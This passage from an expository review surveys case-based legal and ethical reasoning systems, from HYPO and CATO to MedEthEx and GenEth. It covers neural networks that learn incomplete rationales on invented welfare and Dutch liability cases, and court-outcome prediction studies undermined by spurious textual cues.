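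CATO also arranged its factors under more general reasons, so that a student could argue about how much a distinction matters. The outsiders' agreement counts for the plaintiff because it shows an effort to keep the information secret. If Crown could show the same effort in another way, perhaps by strict security at its plant, Crown could play down the missing agreement. If it could not, Kawneer could emphasise the difference. *Case-based reasoning and law* (Rissland, Ashley and Branting, 2006) reports a controlled experiment in which CATO taught the basic skills of case-based argument as effectively as an accomplished human instructor.

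Factors also discard information. HYPO could distinguish *Midland-Ross* because 100 outsiders is far more than a handful, but the factor "told outsiders" is present in both cases. Whoever encodes a case for CATO must decide how many disclosures are enough to count for the defendant, even though the two sides might have wanted to argue about that number.

### When a precedent leaves no choice

HYPO and CATO produce arguments, but neither defines when a precedent compels a result. The philosopher John Horty proposed two definitions. Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain that his work builds on an earlier method of writing a precedent as two rules, one for each side, in which that side's factors support an outcome in its favor. The decision shows which rule prevailed.

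Horty's result model uses only the facts and outcome of a precedent. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains that a precedent forces the same outcome in a new case if every difference between the two cases leaves the new one at least as strong for the winning side, which lawyers call a fortiori reasoning.

The reason model adds the court's reason. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) represents a precedent as a triple (*s*, *X*, *x*), where *s* is the set of factors in the case, *X* is the reason, and *x* is the outcome. The reason is a set of the winner's factors that the court considered sufficient for the outcome, despite all the loser's factors in the case. The decision therefore ranks the reason above all the loser's factors taken together.

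The two models give different tests for when the winner of a precedent must win again:

- Result model: the new case has every factor that favoured the winner in the precedent, and no factor for the loser that the precedent lacked.
- Reason model: the new case has every factor in the stated reason, and no factor for the loser that the precedent lacked.

If the reason includes every factor in the case that favors the winner, the two tests are identical, so the result model is a special case of the reason model.

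Suppose that trade secret law had only four factors:

- P1, for the plaintiff: the defendant had promised to keep the information confidential.
- P2, for the plaintiff: the plaintiff had taken security measures.
- D1, for the defendant: the plaintiff had told outsiders.
- D2, for the defendant: anyone could learn the secret by taking the product apart.

Each of the four factors is present or absent, so there are 16 possible cases. A court has decided one of them, in which P1, P2 and D1 were present and the plaintiff won. The table lists all 16 and marks those that this decision settles for the plaintiff.

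| | No defendant factor | D1 | D2 | D1 and D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No plaintiff factor** | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| **P1** | Settled by the reason "P1" | Settled by the reason "P1" | Open | Open |
| **P2** | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| **P1 and P2** | Settled by the outcome | Settled by the outcome (the precedent) | Open | Open |

The outcome alone settles two cases. The first is identical to the precedent. The second is even stronger for the plaintiff, because it has P1 and P2 and nothing in the defendant's favor.

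If the court also said that the plaintiff won because of P1, the decision settles four cases instead of two, adding P1 alone and P1 with D1. The court ranked the promise of confidentiality (P1) above the disclosure to outsiders (D1) without relying on the security measures. A later court that ruled for the defendant on P1 and D1 would contradict the precedent by ranking D1 above P1.

Once any of these four cases also includes D2, the precedent no longer decides it. The first court never weighed P1 against D2, the fact that anyone could take the product apart, so a later court may distinguish the precedent and rule for the defendant because of D2. The holding then becomes "the plaintiff wins if P1 is present, unless D2 is too". The new holding respects both limits on distinguishing described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because it keeps the old condition and still supports the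 old result. The later court could also rule for the plaintiff.

*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* also mentions a strict model, in which a precedent binds whenever its reason applies. Under this model, P1 would settle all eight cases that contain it, and nobody could distinguish the precedent by pointing to D2.

Now suppose a second court hears the case with all four factors, rules for the defendant, and gives D2 as its reason. It has ranked D2 above P1 and P2 together, so the defendant must win all eight cases in which D2 is present. The two decisions with their reasons settle 12 of the 16 cases, while their outcomes alone would settle six.

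### How much a reason adds

Some of the settled cases would be easy without precedent, because one side has no factors. Only nine of the 16 cases have factors on both sides. Among those nine, the outcome of the first decision settles only the case with exactly the same factors, and the stated reason settles one more, P1 against D1.

A stated reason adds more when the court leaves more of the winner's factors out of it. If *n* factors on the list favour the winner's side, the reason contains *r* of them, and the loser had *l* factors in the precedent, the decision settles 2^(*n*−*r*) × 2^*l* cases. Each of the winner's factors that the court does not rely on doubles the total. With 13 factors for each side, a precedent with three factors for the winner and two for the loser would settle 4,096 cases by its outcome alone, and 16,384 if the court relied on only one of the three. About 67 million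 cases would be possible, though many of the combinations could never occur in practice.

A reason therefore adds information only if it is selective. A judge who lists everything in the winner's favour and concludes that "all this together" justifies the result adds no information beyond the outcome. The information also depends on which factor the judge selects. If the first court had relied on P2, with the same facts and outcome, its decision would have settled the cases with P2 alone and with P2 and D1, and left the corresponding cases with P1 open. A model trained only on the outcome of that decision cannot tell which of the two holdings the court adopted, while a model also trained on the reasons is at least given the answer.

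Real case records may contradict themselves. In an example from *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, a plaintiff wins one case, and another plaintiff with more factors in favour and fewer against then loses. A third case can fall under both decisions, so that a fortiori reasoning requires both sides to win it. The paper handles such conflicts by considering when each case was decided and each court's rank in the hierarchy. A data set of only facts and verdicts lacks this information.

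The main limit of these models is that someone must know the factors beforehand. The count of 16 cases assumes a complete list of relevant facts and agreement about which side each one favours. If the defendant in the next case had bribed an employee, neither model could include the bribe until someone added bribery to the list. Dancy would also reject the assumption that a factor always favours the same side.

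Ashley and another of his students, Stefanie Brüninghaus, tried to automate part of this work with SMILE, a program that looked for factors in written descriptions of cases. It performed worse than the companion program that reasoned from those factors. Language models can attempt both tasks, and researchers have since tested them on factor-based reasoning.

### Truth-Teller and SIROCCO

Programs built on ethical cases raise the same difficulty. *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) describes a program that compares short dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. In one, a young lawyer named Victor has never handled the kind of transaction a client needs and wonders whether to admit it. In another, Terry coaches a children's baseball team and discovers halfway through the season that the star player is three months too old.

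Truth-Teller matches the reasons in the two cases and then compares their strength. Fairness gives both Victor and Terry a reason to tell the truth, but the reason is stronger for Victor because a client depends on a lawyer more than opposing players depend on a coach. Only Terry has the further reason of setting children an example of honesty. The program adapts its comparison to the cases. In another case, a murderer asks Josh where the murderer's one surviving ex-wife lives. When the program compares Victor with Josh, it begins with the threat to her life and concludes that the two dilemmas are difficult to compare.

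McLaren and Ashley asked five professional ethicists to grade 20 of Truth-Teller's comparisons, each of a randomly chosen pair of cases, and two comparisons written by people. The ethicists knew that the set was mixed but not which texts came from the program. Truth-Teller's comparisons averaged 6.3 out of 10 for reasonableness, 6.2 for completeness and 6.1 for sensitivity to context. The human texts averaged 8.2, 7.7 and 7.8, although two of the program's scored higher on all three measures than one of the human ones. Two human texts are too few to measure the difference reliably, and they did not cover the same pairs of cases as the program's. Several ethicists also complained that the program's comparisons never covered what would follow if the facts were different.

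The larger problem is that the researchers had already encoded who the people in each case were, how they were related, what they could do and what reasons they had. Truth-Teller did not have to infer that a coach sets an example to children, because somebody had entered that as one of Terry's reasons.

McLaren's next program, SIROCCO, used real engineering ethics decisions from the Board of Ethical Review at the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). According to NSPE, the board dates from 1954, consists of seven licensed engineers, and has issued more than 650 opinions on how the profession's code of ethics applies to particular circumstances. Each opinion connects general duties, such as protecting public safety, to the facts of a case.

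After studying hundreds of opinions, McLaren and Ashley (2000) proposed that these connections gradually define the principles. The program SIROCCO takes a new problem and retrieves the principles and past cases that seem relevant. It predicted the relevant principles and cases more accurately than competing methods that lacked its information about how earlier opinions had applied the principles. Rissland and colleagues add that the researchers switched the program's knowledge of cases on and off to measure how much past decisions contribute to the meaning of general principles.

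That comparison supports the claim that principles get part of their content from examples, but it tests only retrieval. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) points out that SIROCCO makes no judgments of its own, and a person who has the right principles and precedents can still reach the wrong verdict.

### MedEthEx and GenEth

In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) describe MedEthEx, a program they built to reach verdicts on a single dilemma. A competent adult patient refuses a recommended treatment, and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The team described each case by the harm that the refusal risks, the quality of life that the patient would give up, and whether the decision is fully autonomous. A fully autonomous decision rests on sufficient understanding and is free of outside pressure and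 of internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear. Three levels of harm, three of lost quality of life and two of autonomy give 18 possible cases.

The program trained on four of them, with verdicts based on a book about medical decisions and the views of the project's own ethicist:

- Antibiotic: a patient refuses a life-saving drug because of long-standing religious beliefs. Accept.
- Virus: a patient refuses a drug that would ease some symptoms of a passing illness, because of false rumours that it is unsafe. Accept.
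- Cancer: a patient with incurable cancer refuses treatment that would give him a few more months, having convinced himself that he is free of the disease. Try again.
- Growth: a patient whom others have repeatedly rejected because of a large growth on his face refuses simple surgery, apparently out of depression. Try again.

MedEthEx used inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit every correct example and no incorrect one. It learned the rule that the health worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and the refusal either risks some harm or would greatly reduce the patient's quality of life. Anderson and colleagues report that this rule also covered the other 14 cases.

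Most of this success comes from a fortiori reasoning. The antibiotic case settles all nine cases where the decision is fully autonomous, because no other patient has more to lose than the patient in that case. The table shows the program's verdicts in the other nine.

| Risk of harm | No quality of life lost | Some lost | A great deal lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | Accept (a fortiori) | Accept (virus) | Try again (growth) |
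| **Some** | Try again (program's guess) | Try again (cancer) | Try again (a fortiori) |
| **Severe** | Try again (program's guess) | Try again (a fortiori) | Try again (a fortiori) |

The four training verdicts settle 16 of the 18 cases. In the other two, the refusal risks harm but would not reduce quality of life, and MedEthEx's rule treats that harm as enough reason not to accept the refusal. A rule that gave harm and lost quality of life equal weight would also fit the training verdicts, but it would accept the refusal when the only thing at stake was a risk of "some harm". Anderson and colleagues take the learned principle as support for the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that the duty to avoid harm is stronger than the duty to do good. But the training verdicts fit the opposite view equally well. The learned principle gives harm extra weight because the program is built to favor rules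 with few conditions.

The team had also done the most difficult part before training began. It had chosen the three duties and their scales, and had judged that a depressed patient's resignation made his refusal less than fully autonomous. The program would have had to make these judgments itself if it had been given only the doctor's notes.

GenEth, a later system by the Andersons, begins without a list of features. An ethicist enters a case, names the features that matter, and indicates which action is better. The program then revises its principle to fit all the cases so far. The Andersons used it on cases about reminding patients to take medicine, reconsidering refused treatment, search and rescue, and when a car's automatic system should take over from the driver.

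Anderson and Anderson tested their system by putting 28 questions to five ethicists. The ethicists' answers matched the system's in 123 of 140 instances, or 88%, and the majority did not disagree with it on any question. However, 60% of the questions were training cases, so the test measured whether other ethicists shared the original verdicts more than whether the principles transferred to new cases. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 instances, or 85%.

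GenEth's principle for driving, learned from six cases, shows how a rule can fit its training cases and fail on a new one. One clause makes an action better if it does more to keep the car in its lane, and another makes an action better if it does more to prevent imminent harm to people. Each clause applies whatever else is true. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, and the automatic system would steer back. Taking over is then better than leaving the driver alone under the first clause and worse under the second. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases cannot cover everything and expect further cases to refine the principle.

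GenEth partly answers the objection that people choose the features. If two cases have the same features to the same degree but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction. If both verdicts are right, the description must lack a feature or use too coarse a scale. An ethicist then has to work out what is missing.

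## Experiments on invented cases whose deciding rule is known

A program can agree with nearly every past verdict while ignoring part of the rule behind them, and this failure is harder to notice than a contradiction between two verdicts. Researchers can detect this failure with invented cases, because they wrote the rule and can test each part of it separately.

### A benefit with six conditions

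Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, wanted to know whether a neural network that learned only from past cases could decide new ones on an acceptable rationale. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, invented a welfare benefit that helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. A claimant must meet six conditions:

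- be of pensionable age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man
- have paid contributions in at least four of the last five years
- be married to the patient
- not be absent from the United Kingdom
- have no more than £3,000 in capital
- live within a set distance of the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or beyond that distance if the patient is an out-patient.

He chose different kinds of conditions, as a real statute might contain. The marriage condition is yes-or-no, and the capital condition is a threshold. Sex matters only for people between 60 and 65. A long journey counts for the claimant if the patient is an out-patient and against the claimant otherwise, so no fixed weight for distance can represent this condition.

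Each case had 64 features, of which 12 bore on the six conditions and 52 were noise. Bench-Capon trained his networks on 2,400 cases, half of them eligible. For the refused half, his program made each case fail one condition, using each condition equally often, and filled in the remaining features at random. He tried networks with one, two and three hidden layers, the layers of simple units between the input and the answer. On 2,000 new cases generated in the same way, the networks scored 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% respectively.

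Bench-Capon then invented claimants aged 0 to 100 who met every condition except, in some cases, the one about age. The networks with one and two hidden layers awarded the benefit at almost any age, even to young children. The network with three layers responded to age and sex, but it accepted people who were far too young and set the qualifying ages for men and women 15 years apart instead of five. It also had the lowest accuracy of the three. When he varied the distance and the type of patient, all three networks treated the condition linking them as met every time.

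### How a network can ignore two conditions out of six

Most of the refused claimants failed on several conditions at once. A claimant whom the program generated to fail on age was often, by chance, also unmarried or had too much capital, so a network could correctly refuse the claim without using age.

Bench-Capon calculated how accurate a network could be if it checked only some of the conditions, assuming that a claimant meets any condition left to chance half the time. Of 1,200 refused cases, 200 fail the marriage condition by design. Half of the other 1,000 fail it by chance, so a network that checked only marriage would catch 700. With two conditions it would catch 1,000, with three 1,125, and with four 1,175. It would also get all 1,200 eligible cases right, so checking four conditions would give 98.95% accuracy over the full 2,400.

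The problem is even worse than this, because a random claimant has less than a one in five chance of having paid four contributions out of five, and about a three in ten chance of having little enough capital. With those odds, a network that applied the other four conditions perfectly and ignored age and distance would get only about six cases in 2,400 wrong.

To remove the overlap, Bench-Capon generated test cases in which every refused claimant failed exactly one condition. Accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%. Ignoring two conditions explains only part of the drop, since a network that applied the other four perfectly would have scored 83%. The networks must also have wrongly accepted many claimants who failed only one of those four, such as the limit on capital. They had probably learned to refuse claimants who failed several conditions, which works well on ordinary cases but poorly when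 a single failure is enough for refusal.

The same could happen with the board's decisions about private messages if most of the requests it refused involved both a lack of consent and a hostile motive. The wife who wants to check her husband's flight time would then be a good test case, because she lacks his consent but has no hostile motive.

### The replication and the near-miss remedy

The 1993 result might have been due to the limits of the networks and computers of the time, which improved greatly in later decades. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern training methods, averaged the results over 50 runs, and added training sets of 50,000 cases. They also turned Bench-Capon's probes into test sets. To do well on one of these, a network must have learned a particular part of the rule. They compare these sets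 to unit tests, which check one component of a program at a time. Only age and sex determine the verdict in the age test, while the distance test depends only on distance and the type of patient.

The table gives the results for the network with one hidden layer. In the near-miss sets, each refused claimant fails on exactly one condition.

| Training cases | Ordinary test | Near-miss test | Age test | Distance test |
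|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 98.97% | 72.39% | 52.14% | 50.05% |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.80% | 80.98% | 60.22% | 64.44% |
| 2,400 near-miss | 96.13% | 90.51% | 86.40% | 85.77% |
| 50,000 near-miss | 99.64% | 98.53% | 98.51% | 97.17% |

The scores in the last two columns should be compared with those of a program that gives all or nearly all claimants the same answer. In the age test, 57.5% of claimants are ineligible, so a program that refused everyone would beat the first network by five points. In the distance test, half the claimants are eligible, so a program could score 50.05% by awarding the benefit to nearly all of them.

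Training on twenty times as many ordinary cases helped only a little, adding eight points on the age test and 14 on the distance test. Training on 2,400 near-miss cases gave far better results on both tests than training on 50,000 ordinary ones. The near-miss cases work because they remove the shortcut. If a claimant fails only on age, there is no other failed condition the network could use to predict the refusal.

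A developer who looked only at the ordinary test would have picked the network that had learned much less of the rule. At both sizes, the network trained on ordinary cases scored slightly higher on that test than the one trained on near-miss cases.

These networks were capable of learning both conditions. Steging and colleagues also tried a simplified benefit that depended only on age and distance, with no noise features. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* reports that the one-layer network, trained on 50,000 ordinary cases, scored 99.68% on the age test and 97.75% on the distance test. With two conditions instead of six, a refused claimant has far fewer other unmet conditions that could hide the one being tested.

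The near-miss remedy has limits. In 1993 it moved the age at which the networks began to award the benefit to about 45 for women and 50 for men. The five-year gap was right, but both ages were 15 years too low. In the replication, networks trained on 50,000 near-miss cases used the correct cut-offs of 60 and 65. Networks trained on near misses also had an advantage on the dedicated tests, because the refused claimants in those tests fail on a single condition, as they did in training. The same networks scored well on ordinary cases, which is some evidence that they had not merely adapted to one style of test.

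The larger difficulty is that someone must know the conditions before writing near-miss cases for them. Bench-Capon acknowledged that his own success depended on this, since he could see that the first networks had missed two conditions only because he knew there were six. He also considered whether a real benefit office's files would resemble his ordinary cases or his near-miss ones. People with no hope of qualifying seldom apply, so most refused claims might narrowly fail on one or two conditions. That would make real files more instructive than random cases, but only if claimants understand the rules well enough to judge their chances.

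### Looking for the rule inside the network

Researchers would not need to know the rule in advance if they could read it directly from a trained network. Bench-Capon tried to do this by training a network in reverse, from the verdict to the features, and listing the features that responded most strongly. Ten of the top twelve were relevant to the rule, led by marriage and absence from the country. But two noise features ranked above sex, and distance and type of patient were not on the list, because either can take any value in an eligible case as long as the other matches it. Such a list also doesn't show how features combine. It could show that age and sex both matter, but not that sex matters only between the ages of 60 and 65.

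Newer tools have a similar weakness. *Rationale discovery and explainable AI* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) used SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for estimating how much each feature contributed to a network's output. They showed which features influenced decisions and how that influence changed with the training data. But a network could be highly accurate, respond to the relevant features, and still apply an unsound rule to them.

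Steging and colleagues therefore recommend a procedure that does not require looking inside the network. The developer confirms that overall accuracy is good, asks experts to design test cases for particular parts of the rule, and compares the network's answers on those cases with the correct ones. Not all later studies using the invented benefit have followed all these steps. *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2023) applied a different learning method to 2,000 of the welfare cases and measured its accuracy, but did not thoroughly evaluate the rationale because that was outside its scope.

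### Liability in Dutch law

Because an invented benefit with an odd rule about distance might be unusually hard to learn, Steging and colleagues ran a second experiment with a real rule. The cases were still artificial, but the rule came from the articles of the Dutch civil code on when a person who harms another must pay for the damage. Liability requires that there was damage, that the person's act caused it, that the act was unlawful, and that the act is imputable to the person, meaning that it was their fault or that the law or common opinion holds them responsible for it. If the act broke a statutory duty, that duty must also have been meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.

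Ten yes-or-no features describe each case, so there are 1,024 possible cases, and the person is liable in 112 of them. A network trained on samples covering all 1,024 learned the law perfectly or almost perfectly, but a simple lookup table could do that too. The more realistic version of the experiment used 500 training cases, half with liability and half without, which covered about 35% of the possible cases. The table compares that version's three-layer network with a program that always gives the same answer.

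| Test | Network | Best constant answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases, half with liability | 98.23% | 50% |
| All 1,024 cases | 96.83% | 89.06% (never liable) |
| Cases that turn on unlawfulness | 92.96% | 66.67% (always liable) |
| Cases that turn on imputability | 91.45% | 87.50% (always liable) |

The 91.45% score does not by itself show that the network learned the imputability condition. In 112 of the imputability test's 128 cases, the act is imputable and the person is liable, and the network got those right. Only the other 16 show whether it had learned the condition, and according to the paper it wrongly found liability in 87.5% of them.

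That figure does not match the accuracy in the same paper. If the network decided all 112 imputable cases correctly, an accuracy of 91.45% means it got about 11 of the other 16 wrong, or 68%. The unlawfulness results have a similar mismatch. The average output implies that the network found liability in about 2% of the lawful cases, while the accuracy implies about 21%. By either calculation, the network got most of the non-imputable cases wrong and learned unlawfulness considerably better.

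The reason is that only 16 of the 912 cases without liability fail on imputability alone. A training set with 250 cases without liability would therefore contain about four of them, compared with about 15 that fail on unlawfulness alone. The ordinary test has the same proportions, so a network that got every case that fails on imputability alone wrong would lose less than one percentage point. When few cases depend on one condition alone, a network can have too few examples to learn that condition and still score well on the test.

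### Guarini's networks on killing and letting die

In the welfare and liability experiments, the researchers could check the network against a rule. Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, instead trained networks on moral verdicts that he had not derived from a written rule. He wanted to test an idea from Dancy, the particularist who denies that moral judgment depends on principles. Dancy had suggested that neural networks might show how people learn right from wrong without principles.

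*Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (Wallach, 2007) describes an early version of the network that learned from 22 short cases. For example, Jack killing Jill is permissible if innocent lives are saved, but not if he makes a lot of money. The network classified a further 38 cases fairly well, but it was sensitive to the choice of training cases. It could become biased for or against one sex unless Jack and Jill did the same things with the same verdicts. The welfare networks had the opposite fault of ignoring facts that mattered.

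People often revise a moral verdict by comparing the case with a contrast case, which differs in only one respect, and asking whether that difference justifies a different verdict. Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, concluded that a network might classify cases without principles, but that reclassifying them was more of a problem. His network could not give a rationale for its verdicts, so there was none to examine when two of them seemed to conflict.

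Guarini trained a later network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 more. The cases combined an agent and a victim with killing or letting die, and drew on six motives and eight consequences. The network received each case one phrase at a time. Training went much better when the network had to give a verdict on the incomplete case after each phrase, and some networks could not learn the cases at all without doing so.

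One group of cases came from an argument by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. A person wakes up connected to a famous violinist, who will die unless he can use their kidneys for nine months. Thomson thought the person may leave, and compared this to abortion after rape. Guarini's training set included four examples of letting someone die to escape an imposed burden, labelled permissible, and four of killing for the same purpose, labelled impermissible. The network made the same distinction in all 66 test cases of these two kinds, 33 of each.

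To find out what the network had learned, Guarini probed it with cases much like those in the dedicated test sets. He gave it "Jack kills Jill" with no motive or consequence, which it had never seen, and it classified the act as impermissible. He also replaced the action with a meaningless input, so that Jill did something unspecified to Jack and escaped a burden as a result. The network classified that as permissible. He inferred that, in this network, killing counts against an act, escape from a burden counts in its favour, and killing carries more weight.

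He found further evidence in the network's internal values, which he used to measure how similar the network had made the cases to one another. One case of killing to escape a burden was closer to the permissible cases as a group than to the impermissible ones, even though the network's final answer was "impermissible". His explanation was that escaping the burden made the case more like the permissible ones, while the killing made it more like the impermissible ones. If the network had treated the combination as an indivisible whole, he argued, any resemblance to the permissible cases would be hard to explain.

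Guarini concluded that such networks support Dancy less than Dancy had hoped. Their behaviour is best described by what Guarini calls contributory standards, such as "killing counts against an act". Such a standard fixes whether a feature counts for or against an act but lets its weight vary. He also argues from ordinary judgment about three versions of a case. In the first, a man is stuck in the only exit of a cave, and the people behind him can save themselves only by killing him. In the second they must wound him badly, and in the third they need only ask him to push a little harder. The killing is much more like the wounding than like the request. That resemblance would be hard to explain if saving many lives cancelled the reason against killing him instead of outweighing it.

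The experiment is weaker evidence about morality than about the network, because Guarini chose the verdicts. If killing counted against an act throughout the training set, a network would probably learn to count it that way. The meaningless input is also unlike anything in training, so the network's answer to it is hard to interpret. Networks can also learn features that don't always count in the same direction. Near-miss training taught the distance condition in Bench-Capon's benefit with 97% accuracy.

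### From small networks to language models

The welfare result depends mainly on the cases, so a larger model trained on the same kind of record faces the same problem. When refused claimants usually fail on about four conditions, a rule that leaves out two conditions fits the verdicts almost as well as the full rule. This doesn't settle which of the two rules a language model would learn. Bench-Capon's networks started with no knowledge, but a language model has been trained on text about pensions before it sees its first claim, and might guess that a pensioners' benefit depends on pensionable age. Such background knowledge would help it learn a conventional rule, but could mislead it about an unusual one, such as the requirement that visitors to out-patients live far away, if it assumed something more familiar.

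The small networks also received clean features, such as an age, a distance and a set of yes-or-no answers. A language model would instead read a letter, whose spelling, tone and length might correlate with the verdict. The invented benefit's 52 irrelevant features were random, so they gave no clue to the outcome. Real letters would contain more surface patterns, and those patterns would predict the verdict more reliably.

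A letter can also give reasons, which these training sets lacked. A refusal with the reason "you live too far from the hospital" identifies a condition that failed, even if the claimant failed three others as well. Ordinary cases with reasons might therefore teach a network some of what near-miss cases teach, but these experiments cannot show whether they would, because the networks learned from outcomes only.

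## Predicting real court decisions

Unlike the invented welfare claims, court judgments contain ordinary language, disputed facts and stated reasons. In studies of legal judgment prediction, researchers typically remove the verdict and usually the court's reasoning from published judgments, then train a model to predict the outcome from the remaining text. Steging and colleagues built a separate test for each condition of the welfare benefit, but this is hard to do for a real court because nobody can write out the complete rule behind its decisions. Most studies report only how often the model agrees with the court.

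### Early results

According to Legal Futures' *The robot judge*, a statistical model from 2004 predicted 75% of US Supreme Court cases correctly, compared with 59% for leading academics. The model applied simple decision trees to general facts about each case, such as its subject and the lower court it came from, and did not use the legal arguments.

In *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2017), Katz, Bommarito and Blackman predicted about 28,000 decisions from 1816 to 2015, using only information available before each one. Their random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, got about 70% of the outcomes right. But Zambrano reports in *The Judge Variable* (2025) that predicting a reversal every time would be right in 63% of cases, so the model's advantage was about seven points. Reversals are common because the Court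 chooses which appeals to hear and tends to choose those with a plausible case for reversal.

*Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) used the text of judgments instead. This court hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The study used 584 judgments on three articles of the Convention, which cover torture and degrading treatment, fair trials, and private and family life. Half the judgments found a violation, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

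Aletras and colleagues described each judgment by how often it used the 2,000 most common words and short phrases, and by groups of phrases that tend to occur in similar contexts. A linear classifier, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the results, was right in 79% of cases on average. The account of the facts predicted the outcome best. They took this as support for legal realism, the theory that judges respond much more to the facts of a case than to legal rules.

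### Later scores

Zambrano's survey of the field up to 2025 includes the results below. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds.

| Court and task | Year | Score |
|---|---|---|
| French Court of Cassation, outcome of appeal | 2017 | 98.6% accuracy |
| European Court of Human Rights, 11,000 cases | 2019 | F1 of 82.0 |
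| Swiss Federal Supreme Court, outcome of appeal | 2021 | F1 of 68.5 |
| European Court of Human Rights, 20,000 cases | 2024 | F1 of 71.2 |
| Chinese criminal courts, charge | 2025 | 96.0% accuracy |
| Chinese criminal courts, sentence | 2025 | 54.7% accuracy |

The table shows how much a score depends on what is being predicted. The two Chinese results come from the same study. Predicting the charge is probably easier than predicting the length of the sentence, because a description of a theft usually makes clear that the charge was theft, while the length of the sentence depends on a judge's assessment. The table does not show whether prediction improved over time, because the tasks and data sets differ.

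Most of these predictors are small by the standards of 2026, and current language models would probably beat some of them. But a current model's pretraining data may include the judgment or news reports about it, so the model could reproduce the outcome instead of predicting it. A fair test of forecasting would need cases decided after the model's training data ended.

### Facts written after the decision

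The French score of 98.6% probably overstates how well the model can predict rulings. Zambrano points out that the Court of Cassation drafts its decisions differently depending on the outcome. When it rejects an appeal, it typically introduces the appellant's argument with "alors selon le moyen que", and when it overturns the lower court's ruling, it writes "alors que". A model can therefore predict the outcome from a phrase that has no bearing on who should win.

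Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction: If You Are Going to Do It, Do It Right*, distinguish three tasks:

- Identification means finding the verdict in a text that states it.
- Categorisation means sorting judgments by outcome after removing the verdict, although the court wrote the rest of the text as part of the same judgment.
- Forecasting means using only material that exists before the court decides.

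They reviewed more than 150 papers and found that only about 7% really predicted court decisions.

The 2016 human rights study categorised judgments by outcome. Aletras and colleagues had no access to the applications or the parties' briefs, so they used published judgments instead, and they acknowledged that the Court might have tailored its account of the facts to the outcome. They argued that this problem was limited because the Court mostly relies on facts that national courts have already established, it has to appear impartial, and the parties seldom dispute its account. These reasons make deliberate slanting less likely, but they don't rule out drafting habits like the French ones, which can reveal the outcome unintentionally.

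*ClassActionPrediction* (Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues, 2022) studied American class actions, which are lawsuits on behalf of large groups. Medvedeva and McBride report that this study reached 67% accuracy from the plaintiffs' claims. The two Supreme Court models, which also used information from before the decision, reached 70% and 75%. All three scores are far below the highest in the table, but the courts and baselines differ, so the gap cannot measure how much a court's own text reveals about the outcome. An experiment that removes these clues from the text provides better evidence.

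### Removing distracting features

Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, began with a widely used data set that labels each case by whether the Court found any violation. Half of its 7,100 training cases are labelled "violation" and half "non-violation". But 2,608 of the 3,549 "non-violation" cases were inadmissible, meaning the Court had rejected them on formal or procedural grounds, such as a missed deadline, without considering whether anyone's rights had been violated. A model that learned only to recognise inadmissible cases would match 87% of the training labels.

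Inadmissible cases are easy to recognise. Their facts section usually begins with the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer, while in other cases these details appear in an earlier section that the data set omits. As a result, the word "represented" appears in 68% of the "non-violation" cases and only 17% of the "violation" cases. A rule based on this one word would match about 75% of the training labels. When the researchers inserted the word into the facts of a case that had ended in a violation, trained models changed their prediction.

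The missing section also affected the paragraph numbers, because the facts start at a higher number when another section comes first. A model trained with the numbers had an F1 of 81. Its score fell to 51, roughly what guessing would give, when the researchers removed the numbers from the test cases. But a new model trained without the numbers scored 83 by using other features of the text, relevant or not. So a developer who removes one such clue, retrains the model and sees no fall in accuracy can't conclude that the original model didn't use it.

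To find more distracting features, the researchers trained small decision trees to predict outcomes from single words. They collected the words the trees used, removed them from the data, and repeated the process with new trees. An expert on the Court then marked the collected words that were irrelevant to legal reasoning. These included "represented", "national" and "lawyer" and, for a related task, the names of months. The researchers also treated the length of the facts and the identity of the accused state as distractions.

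They then used adversarial training to stop the model from relying on these features. For each type of distraction, they added a component trained to detect it from the model's internal summary of the case. Training adjusted the summary to make the outcome easy to predict and the distraction hard to detect.

To check whether the model now relied on better evidence, the researchers compared the paragraphs that most influenced its predictions with those that experts had marked as relevant in a sample of cases. If the expert had marked ten paragraphs, the researchers took the model's ten most influential and counted how many the expert had also marked. The table gives the average overlap.

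| What the model predicts | Random paragraphs | Original model | Paragraph numbers removed | All listed distractions addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there was any violation | 28.2% | 29.7% | 31.5% | 34.5% |
| Which articles the applicant invoked | 36.7% | 39.1% | 41.5% | 44.8% |
| Which articles the state violated | 36.7% | 40.1% | 41.9% | 46.0% |
| The same, given the articles invoked | 36.7% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 44.9% |

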